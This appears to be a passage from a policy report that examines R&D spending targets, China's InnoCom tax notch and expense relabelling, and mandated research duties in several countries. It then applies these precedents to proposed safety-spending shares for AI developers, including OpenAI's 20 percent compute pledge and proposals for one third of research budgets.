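*Empirical Evidence on R&D Targeting and Transitions* (Alvarez, Bravo-Ortega and Poniachik, 2015) also found that most of the 53 countries whose targets it collected had missed them. It then looked for large, rapid increases in research intensity in 62 countries between 1960 and 2007, whether or not the country had a target. Such increases were rare, and private companies were a main driver. They were more common in countries with higher incomes, more patents and scientific publications, stronger intellectual property rights and more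 technology exports. Several of these factors could as easily result from research as cause it.

Many targets fail partly because governments choose unrealistic numbers. Van Pottelsberghe compared the EU countries' targets for 2010 with their research intensity in 2004 and found that the countries furthest below 3 percent had promised the largest increases. Some planned to raise their research intensity two- to fourfold in six years. Carvalho noticed that some governments aim for the OECD average, which moves as other countries raise their spending. He calls 3 percent "a kind of magical number" that has been in use since the 1960s.

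Even a much lower target can be too high for some countries to meet. African governments adopted a goal of spending 1 percent of GDP on research in the Lagos Plan of Action in 1980, and the African Union endorsed the same goal in 2006. UNESCO estimates that sub-Saharan Africa was still spending only about half a percent in 2018. In a country with few companies that do research, the government has to provide most of the money, and it has to weigh research against schools, clinics and debt payments. The 1 percent goal did not change that choice, and African leaders set no penalty for missing it.

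### Whether targets raise spending

Whether a government met its target does not show whether the target raised spending. Germany planned to reach 3 percent by 2010, then postponed the deadline to 2015, when it spent 2.9 percent. It reached 3.02 percent in 2017, as Tooze recounts in an article for the Campaign for Science and Engineering. Germany failed Carvalho's test, but its ratio rose from a little over 2.5 percent around 2000 to 3.1 percent in 2024. Britain reached its target through a statistical revision. In the United States, President Obama set a goal of more than 3 percent in 2009, and the country passed it in 2019, though few people would give his speech much of the credit.

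Measuring a target's effect requires an estimate of what the country would have spent without it. Few similar countries without targets are available for comparison because, as Carvalho notes, every EU country and nearly every OECD country has set one. Governments also choose when to adopt targets. A finance minister who already intends to raise the research budget has good reason to announce a target first, and the target would then precede the increase without causing it.

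Neither of the two large studies overcomes these problems, so neither provides a convincing causal estimate of the effect of targets on spending. Carvalho compares promises with results, while Alvarez and colleagues look for conditions that tend to accompany a rising ratio.

The Baltic countries allow a rough comparison because they have similar histories, joined the EU on the same day in 2004 and share its 3 percent target. Between 2014 and 2024, research intensity rose from 1.41 to 1.99 percent in Estonia, from 0.71 to 0.92 percent in Latvia and from 1.03 to 1.04 percent in Lithuania, according to Via Baltica. The common target cannot explain why Estonia gained 0.58 percentage points and Lithuania almost none. It might still have helped all three, but its effect must have been small compared with whatever caused the differences between them.

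The EU's own history is also ambiguous. Its ratio of research spending to GDP was flat in the decade before the Barcelona target and has risen by a few tenths of a percentage point since, which is consistent with the target having helped a little. But GDP fell in 2009 and 2020, which raised the ratio without any extra research, and American research intensity rose much faster over the last decade. The evidence is fairly strong that the target had no large effect on the EU's total spending, but it is too weak to show whether there was a small effect or none.

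### When extra money raises researchers' pay

Even when a target raises spending, the amount of research may rise by less. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years. If governments and companies suddenly want more research, they compete for the same people and bid up their pay.

Suppose a country employs 100,000 researchers at €100,000 each and has no other research costs. It then raises its research budget by 20 percent, from €10 billion to €12 billion. If pay rises by 8 percent, the new budget covers about 111,000 researchers, so 20 percent more money buys 11 percent more research. If nobody new can be found, pay rises by 20 percent and the amount of research stays the same. The official ratio of research spending to GDP would rise by the same amount in both cases.

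In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used a large American household survey to compare the pay of scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending. Pay rose significantly when the government spent more, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depended heavily on the defence budget. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government money buys may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay their researchers more, so public spending could displace some private research.

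Later economists mostly accept the mechanism but dispute how much it matters over longer periods. In the 2019 review of innovation policy discussed earlier, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams treat a completely fixed number of scientists as an extreme case. Immigrants can fill some posts quickly, other workers can move into research, and higher pay should eventually attract more students. They conclude that a government that wants more research should also increase the supply of people who can do it. Carvalho similarly argues that education and training matter as much for innovation as research intensity, and that governments can control them more easily.

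A target that rises gradually over ten years leaves time to train researchers, while a sudden increase is more likely to go into higher pay. An AI developer that had to triple its safety budget within a year would face the same problem if experienced safety researchers were scarce. It might hire them from universities or from rival developers' safety teams, which would raise its own safety share by more than the world's supply of safety research. A share of compute would be easier to reach quickly, because developers can reassign chips much faster than anyone can train researchers, but developers would still need people who knew how to use those chips for safety research.

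### The dispute over keeping targets

Defenders of national targets value them mainly for their effect inside governments. Research pays off slowly, and a finance ministry looking for savings can cut it without many voters noticing. A research minister can cite a public target in budget negotiations, and journalists and opposition parties can easily check whether the government has kept its word. The Commission also hoped that a common goal would create a "joint dynamic" in which each country raised its spending alongside the others, though it never expected them all to reach 3 percent. Tooze credits Germany with continuing to push after it missed its deadlines, helped by a national technology strategy that the government published in 2006. After passing 3 percent, Germany set a new target of 3.5 percent for 2025.

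The 3 percent target still has support despite all the failures to meet it. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi repeated the figure in his report on European competitiveness, according to MACE Magazine's *EU Boosts Research Spending but Misses Long Standing Three Per Cent Target*. EU-LIFE wants the Commission's proposed law to include more concrete and ambitious investment provisions.

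Critics object that a spending target rewards quantity rather than quality. When the CBI, a British business lobby, called for a national target of 3 percent, the free-market Adam Smith Institute replied in *R&D's great but why a target for spending on it?* that this was "never mind the quality, feel the width". The complaint has some force, but it applies to almost any budget, and few people conclude that governments should stop planning their spending. Carvalho makes a more damaging objection, arguing that repeatedly missing targets discredits both the indicator and the governments that use it. He also points out that many targets outlast the political cycle, so policymakers' commitment may change before the deadline.

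Several critics would keep some kind of target but change what it covers. Carvalho suggests that governments promise to raise research spending by a given percentage or amount each year, which would at least remove GDP from the calculation. Van Pottelsberghe considers targets for business research either wishful thinking or a hidden attempt to change a country's mix of industries. He wants EU governments to bring their own research funding up to 1 percent of GDP, a level that none of them had reached in 2006. He would encourage business research by making it more profitable, for example with a single EU patent. In 2004, a European patent valid in 13 countries cost more than €20,000, compared with €1,800 for an American one.

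His version puts the obligation on whoever controls the spending, as a safety share for AI developers would. The record of national targets is therefore a poor guide to whether developers could reach such a share. It is more useful for showing what happens when there is no consequence for breaking a promise.

Finland has tried both kinds of target. *Targeting R&D intensity in Finnish innovation policy* (Deschryvere, Husso and Suominen, 2021) reports that the country has been setting targets for research intensity for almost 50 years. In 2019 Finland adopted a goal of 4 percent of GDP by 2030, but the paper found two years later that the government had introduced relatively few measures to reach it. In 2022 the Finnish parliament passed a law that commits the state to raising its research funding to 1.2 percent of GDP by 2030. The other 2.8 percent would have to come mostly from companies,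 and the law does not require them to spend anything.

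## How firms respond to rules that set a research share

Some governments have gone further than Finland's and tied a company's tax bill, or its permission to operate, to the share of its money it spends on research. These rules are the closest precedents for a safety share because they apply to individual firms, which control their own budgets.

### China's tax cut for research spending

InnoCom is a Chinese programme that cuts a firm's income tax rate to 15 percent if its research spending reaches a set percentage of its sales. Before 2008 the threshold was 5 percent for every firm, and Chinese-owned firms that fell short were taxed at 33 percent. A reform in 2008 lowered the standard rate to 25 percent and replaced the single threshold with three, which depend on the firm's size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies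 how firms responded, using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011.

Economists call this kind of threshold a notch, a point where a small change in behaviour sharply changes the whole tax bill. Suppose a firm has sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million yuan. If it spends 2.9 percent of sales on research, it pays 25 million yuan in tax. Spending another 1 million yuan on research brings it to 3 percent and cuts its tax by about 10 million yuan, to just under 15 million.

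An ordinary tax credit grows with every additional yuan a firm spends on research, whereas a notch gives the firm the whole tax cut once its research share reaches a threshold. A firm that raises its share from 1 to 2 percent but stays below the threshold gets nothing, while a firm that was already at 5 percent gets the full tax cut for research it would have done anyway.

Firms must meet other conditions besides the research threshold. At least 30 percent of a firm's workers must have a college degree, 10 percent must work on research, and 60 percent of its sales must come from high-tech products. Firms also have to apply, pass a special audit and show that they met the criteria in the previous three years. The 2008 reform brought the finance ministry and the national tax authority into certification, which local science officials had previously handled alone.

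If firms respond to a notch, unusually many of them should report spending at or just above it. This pattern, called bunching, is very clear in the Chinese data. In 2011, small firms bunched at 6 percent, medium-sized firms at 4 percent and large firms at 3 percent, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates until 2008, so they had little reason to join InnoCom, and they did not bunch. After the reform ended those rates, they bunched at 3 percent like other large firms. It is hard to think of an explanation for this other than InnoCom's tax cut.

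To measure the response, Chen and colleagues estimated what firms would have reported spending on research without the notch. They counted the firms at each level of research intensity, fitted a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and extended it across the range near the threshold, where firms might have changed their behaviour. Compared with the curve, there were too few firms just below the threshold and too many at or above it. The shortfall and the excess were about the same size, as expected if firms had moved from below the threshold to at or above it.

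The rise in reported research shown in the table is the average for all firms that the notch could have affected, including those that did not respond to it.

| Annual sales | Threshold | Rise in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
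| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

Many firms did not respond even though the tax cut was large. In 2011, about half of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, as did about 80 percent of such small firms. Some of these firms spent almost enough on research to qualify, so the other conditions and the cost of certification probably kept them out.

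### How much of the increase was relabelling

The last column of the table is the evidence for relabelling. Chinese accounting rules treat research as one type of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment. A firm that needs a higher research figure can therefore relabel some of these other expenses as research. Inventing expenses is harder, because China's value-added tax system keeps a record of invoices between firms and their suppliers.

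For each size of firm, non-research administrative costs dropped sharply at the threshold, which should not have happened if firms had reached it only by doing more research. For large firms, the drop equaled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no such drop when they checked each group at the thresholds for firms of other sizes.

Relabelling may not explain the whole drop. A firm that starts keeping careful research accounts may find real research that it had recorded as office work, and a firm may also cut administrative costs to pay for research. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other estimates barely changed.

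They then built a model in which each firm chooses how much research to do and how much other spending to relabel as research, given the tax cut and the risk of punishment. They fitted the model to the bunching, the drop in administrative costs and the productivity of firms on each side of the threshold. On average, 24.2 percent of the research that participating firms reported was relabelled spending. The share ranged from 4.3 percent for a firm at the 10th percentile to 42.3 percent for one at the 90th. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled more because they had less to gain from real research.

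This 24.2 percent is a share of all the research firms reported, most of which they would have done without the programme, so relabelling accounts for a larger share of the increase. If a firm reports research spending of exactly 3 percent of sales and has relabelled 24.2 percent of that, its real research is 2.27 percent of sales. In the model, the median participating firm raised its real research by 16.4 percent. If this firm did the same, it started at 1.95 percent. Its reported spending then rose by 1.05 percentage points, of which 0.73 points, or about 70 percent, was relabelling. This is only a rough estimate because it combines an average with a median.

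Earlier versions of the study gave lower figures for the real increase in research. In a working paper with the same title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) divided the fall in other administrative costs (0.33 percent of sales) by the rise in reported research (0.89 percent of sales) and estimated that 37 percent of the rise was relabelled spending. They cautioned that this method assumes that all firms relabelled to the same extent. A draft by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) had put the share at 45 percent, which is uncomfortably far from the 2018 estimate.

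This relabelling happened in a programme with better safeguards than most, including advance registration and an audit of every applicant. The relabelled items were also fairly ordinary, and an auditor with enough time can usually tell a travel bill from a laboratory experiment. Experts can disagree about whether a project at an AI developer is safety research or capability research, so firms would probably relabel at least as much under a safety share with similar auditing.

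The Chinese evidence on the denominator, sales, is more encouraging. A firm could have raised its research intensity by understating its sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sudden fall in sales at the thresholds. Nor did firms overstate their sales to get into a larger size group with a lower threshold. Customers' invoices made false sales figures risky, and managers had reason not to understate sales because their performance was judged on them. Neither protection would apply to a safety share that used the research budget as its denominator. Customers have no invoices for a developer's research budget, and few outsiders would notice if the developer reclassified a training run as a product cost.

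### What the programme bought

Firms did more real research. In the model, a participating firm at the 10th percentile raised its real research by 10 percent and one at the 90th percentile by 29 percent. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real research lets a firm produce 9 percent more from the same inputs. This estimate is within the range that other economists have found in richer countries.

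The programme itself raised productivity by much less, because it fell well short of doubling any firm's research. In the published model, the average firm near the threshold became 0.8 percent more productive. The 2018 working paper used a more direct comparison and found a gain of 1.2 percent between 2009 and 2011. Simply comparing participants with other firms would have exaggerated the benefit, since participants were 13.5 percent more productive than firms in the same range that stayed out.

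Economists can use productivity to check whether the reported research was real. If all of it had been other spending relabelled as research, productivity should not have improved. Safety research has no comparable measure.

In Chen and colleagues' model, a bigger tax cut produced more real research but also more relabelling. With a threshold of 6 percent, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share of reported research by almost 10 percentage points. A lower threshold attracted firms with worse research opportunities. The tax cut result suggests that a heavier fine for missing a safety share could make the reported figures less trustworthy unless auditing also improved.

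They also compared InnoCom with an ordinary tax credit like the American one. If firms report honestly, the credit is far cheaper, at 0.15 on the study's measure of tax revenue lost for each unit of real research gained, against 2.5 for InnoCom. But if firms also relabel 24 percent of their reported research under the credit, its figure rises to 4.13, because most of the response is then relabelling. The two policies cost the same when firms relabel about 14 percent under the credit.

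Under a notch, only firms that apply for the tax cut need an audit, so inspectors can examine each one more closely than under a credit, which every firm with research has a reason to claim. A safety share for the few leading AI developers would allow even closer inspection, because a regulator could keep several inspectors at each company.

Whether InnoCom was worthwhile depends on how much other firms learn from the additional research. Without these spillovers, Chen and colleagues estimate that the programme lowered welfare by 0.14 percent, almost entirely because firms spent money on certification and relabelling. It breaks even if doubling research at all research-performing firms makes each of them 6.9 percent more productive through what it learns from the others. Other studies put this effect at around 20 percent, which would make the programme a modest success despite the relabelling.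 A safety share could similarly be worthwhile despite some waste if the real increase in safety research is valuable enough, but judging this requires knowing how large that increase is.

### Legal duties to spend

InnoCom offers a reward that firms can turn down. A safety share would more likely be mandatory. Governments have imposed research requirements on a few industries where companies depend on public licences.

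Brazil requires both oil companies and electricity distributors to spend a share of their revenue on research. Oil companies' concession contracts require them to spend 1 percent of gross revenue from their largest fields on research, under rules from the national petroleum agency. Law 9,991 of 2000 requires electricity distributors to spend 1 percent of their net operating revenue on research and energy efficiency, under rules from the electricity regulator. Because these amounts depend on revenue, a rise in the oil price increases oil companies' research budgets even if they have no good projects to fund. In 2021 a new law took electricity research money that companies had not committed to projects and moved it out of research into a fund that helps to hold down power bills.

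Offshore oil operators in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador have a similar duty. In November 2004 the board that regulates the industry there adopted guidelines that require operators to spend a percentage of their revenue on research and development, or on education and training, in the province. The board made compliance a condition of its authorisations for two existing projects, Hibernia and Terra Nova, and backdated the duty to April. It had already approved local benefits plans for both projects, and the guidelines required new spending beyond those plans.

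Counting education and training makes the duty easier to meet, but it also lets an operator comply without doing any additional research. A safety share that counted staff courses would have the same weakness.

Two American investors in the projects, Mobil and Murphy Oil, brought a claim in 2007 under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). They estimated their past and future losses at about 66 million Canadian dollars, according to the Government of Canada's account of the case. They argued that the guidelines were unfair to investors and broke a NAFTA rule against forcing them to buy or favour local goods and services.

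In 2012 the tribunal rejected the first argument, because Canada had never clearly promised not to introduce such a duty, but it accepted the second. Canada had argued that research was not a "service" in NAFTA's sense and that operators could do the research themselves instead of buying it. The tribunal disagreed on both points and found that, in practice, the guidelines would require local spending.

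Canada also relied on a reservation it had made when it signed NAFTA, which covered the legislation behind the board and later measures made under it. Two of the three arbitrators decided that the reservation did not cover the guidelines, because the guidelines were inconsistent with the benefits plans that the board had approved earlier. The third, Philippe Sands, dissented. ABLawg, the University of Calgary's law blog, also criticised the majority's interpretation, calling it "absurdly narrow" in the full title of its post *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion* (2013).

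The arbitrators' method of calculating damages is useful for thinking about a safety share. They started with the amount that the guidelines required and subtracted what the companies would have spent on research and training in the ordinary course of business. The difference is the spending that would not have happened without the duty, or its additionality. The majority would compensate the investors only for actual losses, including current shortfalls secured by a promissory note, a line of credit or a bond. It refused to award damages for future losses, which it considered too speculative.

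In 2015 the tribunal awarded Mobil 13.9 million Canadian dollars and Murphy 3.4 million, plus interest, for 2004 to 2012. This was about a quarter of what they had claimed. The award shows that the duty was a burden, since a company that already spent enough on research would have had no shortfall and no damages. The arbitrators had to work out what the guidelines cost the two investors, and had no reason to assess whether the research produced anything useful.

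Canada failed to get an Ontario court to overturn the award, and it paid in April 2016. It had kept enforcing the research requirement in the guidelines, which left it at risk of having to reimburse a foreign investor for the spending. Mobil brought a second claim over spending in 2012 to 2015, as UNCTAD's *Mobil v. Canada (II)* records.

The legal problem came largely from the requirement to spend the money in the province. A safety share that let developers do the research anywhere would avoid that objection, though it might appeal less to politicians who want local jobs. The dispute over the benefits plans also suggests that the owner of a large data centre would have a stronger argument against a spending duty if the government added it after approving the project than if it stated the duty at the start.

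### When a floor becomes a ceiling

A minimum share is meant to raise spending by firms below it, but it may also lower spending by firms above it. The best evidence for this second effect comes from a rule on social spending, not research. India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain size or profit thresholds to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit on corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as education or health projects. *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) notes that under the original rule, a company that spent less could comply by explaining why. India has since required companies to transfer unspent money to a public fund or, for continuing projects, to a special account.

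The government sets the amount of spending but gives companies broad discretion over what they support, as many advocates of a safety share would. *Beyond disclosure* reports that a committee of the board draws up the policy and plans the spending, and that the law was expected to cover more than 3,000 companies and generate about $2 billion in CSR spending.

In an earlier version of their paper, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) collected detailed spending data by hand for a group of large firms. The law led firms that had spent less than the 2 percent minimum to increase their CSR spending, and firms that had spent more to reduce theirs towards it.

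Some of this could have happened without the law, because firms that give unusually large or small amounts one year often return closer to their usual level the next. But there are also good reasons to expect a minimum to discourage generosity. Before the law, a company that spent 3 percent could present itself as a leader. Afterwards, its competitors could all claim to meet the national standard, and its shareholders could ask why it was spending 50 percent more than the law required.

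The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose two developers each have a research budget of $1 billion. One spends 10 percent of it on safety and the other spends 2 percent, for a total of $120 million. The government then sets a minimum of 5 percent, so the second developer adds $30 million. If the first stays at 10 percent, the total rises to $150 million, but if it cuts its share to 5 percent, the total falls to $100 million. The rule increases total safety spending only if the first developer stays above 7 percent. Both developers comply in all these cases, so a regulator that counted only violations would miss a fall in the total.

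This matters for where to set the minimum, and may also be a reason to forbid developers to cut their existing share. It is a weaker argument against having a minimum at all, because if nearly every developer is well below the minimum, few could cut their share down to it.

### A firm at 2.5 percent

Suppose the invented Chinese firm with sales of 1 billion yuan starts further from the threshold, spending 25 million yuan on research, or 2.5 percent of sales. It has 60 million yuan of other administrative costs and a taxable profit of 100 million yuan. To qualify for the lower tax rate, it must report 30 million yuan of research. It could do 5 million yuan of additional research, or do 2 million and relabel 3 million yuan of office salaries and travel as research.

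| Million yuan | Stay at 2.5% | All real | Part relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported research | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Real research | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Other administrative costs, as reported | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Profit before tax | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Tax | 25 | 14.25 | 14.7 |
| Profit after tax | 75 | 80.75 | 83.3 |

In both of the last two columns, the firm reports a research intensity of 3 percent, a fifth higher than before, but in the last column its real intensity is only 2.7 percent. The 3 million yuan it relabelled as research is a tenth of the research it reports and three fifths of the reported increase. The government gives up 10.3 million yuan in tax for 2 million yuan of new research, or more than 5 yuan for each yuan. If the firm had reported honestly, the government would have given up 2.15 yuan for each yuan of new research.

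Before certification costs, the firm gains 5.75 million yuan by qualifying honestly, so the tax cut is large enough to pay for real research. Relabelling other spending as research adds another 2.55 million yuan. Honesty would be the better choice if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) were more than 2.55 million yuan.

An inspector looking only at this firm would see its other administrative costs fall from 6 to 5.7 percent of sales, which a cheaper office lease could easily explain. Chen and colleagues could detect relabelling because they had data on thousands of firms and could see that costs fell right at the research share where the tax cut began. There are too few leading AI developers to repeat that test, so an auditor would have to examine their projects.

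If the law required the firm to spend 3 percent on research and offered no tax cut, doing 5 million yuan of additional research would lower its after-tax profit by 3.75 million at the standard tax rate. Relabelling 5 million of other spending as research would cost it nothing unless someone caught it.

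## Safety shares proposed and pledged for AI developers

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The best-known safety share in AI is a voluntary promise, unlike the legal duties on oil companies in Brazil and Newfoundland. OpenAI made it on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post that launched a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means making such systems follow human intent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, were to lead the team.

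OpenAI gave no reason for choosing 20 percent, but it explained that the work would need many chips because it hoped to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a vast scale. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

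It was unclear how much compute OpenAI had promised. The main account of what followed is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, by the Fortune journalist Kahn (2024). One of his sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to mean a fifth of its future compute.

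The table compares these readings for a hypothetical developer that has 100 units of compute in the first year and three times as much each year after that.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |
| 20% of first-year compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
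| 5% of first-year compute, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading provides 40 times as much compute as the two least generous ones. In the second row, the developer keeps its promise by setting aside 20 units every year, but safety's share of that year's compute falls from 20 percent to 6.7, then 2.2 and finally 0.7 percent. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered or rented but not yet received. Including them would make the promised amount larger, but safety's share would still shrink if the company later obtained much more compute than it had planned.

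### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips from the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget rounds, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

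Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure its compute. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike made part of the same complaint publicly after resigning in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

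OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after launching it, and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company described this as moving them into its broader research arm. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that future safety work would focus more on testing models under development. A sensible argument for this arrangement is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it sooner. But the reorganization also removed the separate compute budget that would have been easiest to compare with the pledge.

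### OpenAI's reply

Five US senators (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. They left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date" and its four-year period. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the pledge.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise of 20 percent over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Because he answered yes, he did not need to give the current figure. Kwon still limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had already secured, and maintained that it had always covered safety work across the company. Altman dropped the limit the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing that OpenAI would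 give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company.

The original post supports OpenAI on one point, that it had not promised all the compute to the new team. OpenAI called the team its main bet but expected "many teams to contribute". However, it did promise the compute for superintelligence alignment, and it described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. The 2024 version counts both kinds of work. A better filter for ChatGPT could therefore help OpenAI reach 20 percent under the later wording but not under the original one.

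Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on when the compute was due. The four years end in July 2027, so if most of the compute could come in the last year, the shortage in 2023 and 2024 did not break the literal commitment. That schedule would even have suited the plan, since an automated researcher would need most of its chips after the team had built it. But it would also mean that nobody could check the promise until the final year, and that the promise was little help to a team that needed chips earlier.

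### One third of research budgets

A few months later, in October 2023, Bengio and other scientists, most of them from universities, proposed a larger share. In a paper, they asked large technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. *Science* published a version in 2024 with the same request.

Their reasons support spending more on safety, but not one third in particular. They argued that humanity was spending vast resources on making AI more powerful and far less on making it safe, and that more capable models were unlikely to solve some of the safety problems by themselves. They introduced the number with the words "given the stakes", without estimating what the research would cost or explaining why a quarter would be too little. A third is also less than the equal funding for safety and capability that their wording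 suggests.

A joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists followed on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. It came out of a meeting near Oxford, and *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) includes the full text. The 19 signatories called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on AI safety. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", presumably meaning a third of public spending on AI research.

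The joint statement leaves out "ethical use", so fewer kinds of spending count toward its share than under the earlier proposal. Its English text asks for spending on "AI safety", while its Chinese text asks for spending on AI safety research. A developer could argue that routine monitoring of its models counts under the English wording, but this would be harder to argue under the Chinese wording.

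The signatories justified the commitment by citing the "immense research progress" that safe AI would require, but they too did not derive the number. Their agreement with Bengio and colleagues adds little independent support for it, because six of them, including all four people who convened the meeting, also co-wrote the earlier paper. The statement's main contribution was to have scientists from both China and the West endorse the same minimum, which matters because developers on each side worry about falling behind the other.

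### A floor of 25 percent of all compute

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, has a different purpose. It was written in August 2026 in response to an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers had just signed, asking the American government to support work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The proposal is a set of tentative ideas that the group developed in about a week.

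One of its options would have the government set two minimum shares of each developer's compute. For example, developers would have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. They would have to publish most of the safety research, and they could also donate the safety compute to non-profit organisations. The customer minimum lets developers keep earning money while they slow down, and the safety minimum directs some of the freed compute towards reducing risk.

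The group offers 25 percent only as an example and would start at around 5 percent, so that the government could live with the result even if developers effectively spent all the compute set aside for safety on capability research. This reason concerns what happens if the rule fails, so it doesn't show how much safety research the world needs. The group also recommends piloting a minimum of 5 to 20 percent before any larger slowdown.

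Even at 25 percent, the safety compute would probably produce some capability progress. The AI Futures Project assumes that this progress would equal what developers could get from another 5 percent of their compute. The effective share for capability would then be 10 percent, twice the official share.

### Shares in proposed laws

Legislators have mostly preferred tools other than safety shares. California state senator Josh Becker announced an exception, the Frontier AI Safety Act, in October 2026. It would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the amount publicly and let an independent party verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW gives no percentage and does not specify whether developers would measure research in money, staff or compute. These details could change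 the law's cost many times over, as the different readings of OpenAI's pledge show.

Federal proposals have concentrated on tests and disclosure. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would require independent safety audits and incident reports and would protect whistleblowers, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. The bill's requirements include safety tests, published safety plans and regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither summary mentions a minimum share of spending for safety.

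Anthropic's approach would still require officials to decide what counts as AI research spending, which is the denominator in the one-third proposals. Under the framework behind its bill, the rules would apply to developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would need much less precision than a safety share requires, though, because most leading developers are probably well above the threshold.

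### The proposals on one scale

The proposals are hard to compare because the one-third proposal is a share of a research budget, while the figures from OpenAI and the AI Futures Project are shares of all compute. The next table converts them, assuming that developers divide research money and research compute in the same proportions. In every row except the last, customers get 45 percent of compute, as in Gan's hypothetical example. The figures for capability, safety and customers are percentages of all compute.

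| Proposal | Customers | Capability | Safety | Safety as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example, with no new rule | 45 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| One third of research | 45 | 37 | 18 | 33% |
| Equal shares for safety and capability | 45 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50% |
| OpenAI's pledge at 20 percent of all compute | 45 | 35 | 20 | 36% |
| The same amount after compute has tripled three times | 45 | 54 | 0.7 | 1.3% |
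| AI Futures Project's example | 70 | 5 | 25 | 83% |

OpenAI's pledge, read as generously as possible, was slightly more ambitious than the proposals for a one-third share. If the pledged amount stayed fixed, its share would fall far below one third within three years.

The AI Futures Project's safety share of 25 percent of total compute is 83 percent of research compute, well above one third, because the proposal leaves so little for capability research. The two proposals differ mostly in how much capability research they would allow. Compared with Gan's example, a one-third rule would cut capability compute by 27 percent, while the AI Futures Project's minimums would cut it by 90 percent. If customers received 70 percent of compute, a one-third rule would require 10 percent of the total for safety and allow 20 percent for capability research.

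However, safety's share of the research budget can differ from its share of research compute. Suppose the invented developer with a $6 billion research budget spends $4 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and other costs. It could meet a one-third budget target by spending $1.2 billion on safety staff and $0.8 billion on their compute. Safety would then have a third of the research budget but only a fifth of the research compute. Developers whose safety work needs many people but little compute would find a budget target easier to meet than a compute target.

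### The dispute over a single number

Critics can fairly call all these numbers arbitrary. A third of research spending may be far too little if controlling advanced AI is very difficult, but would waste a great deal of money if a few cheap methods are enough. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Carvalho's complaint that governments rarely justify their research targets applies here too.

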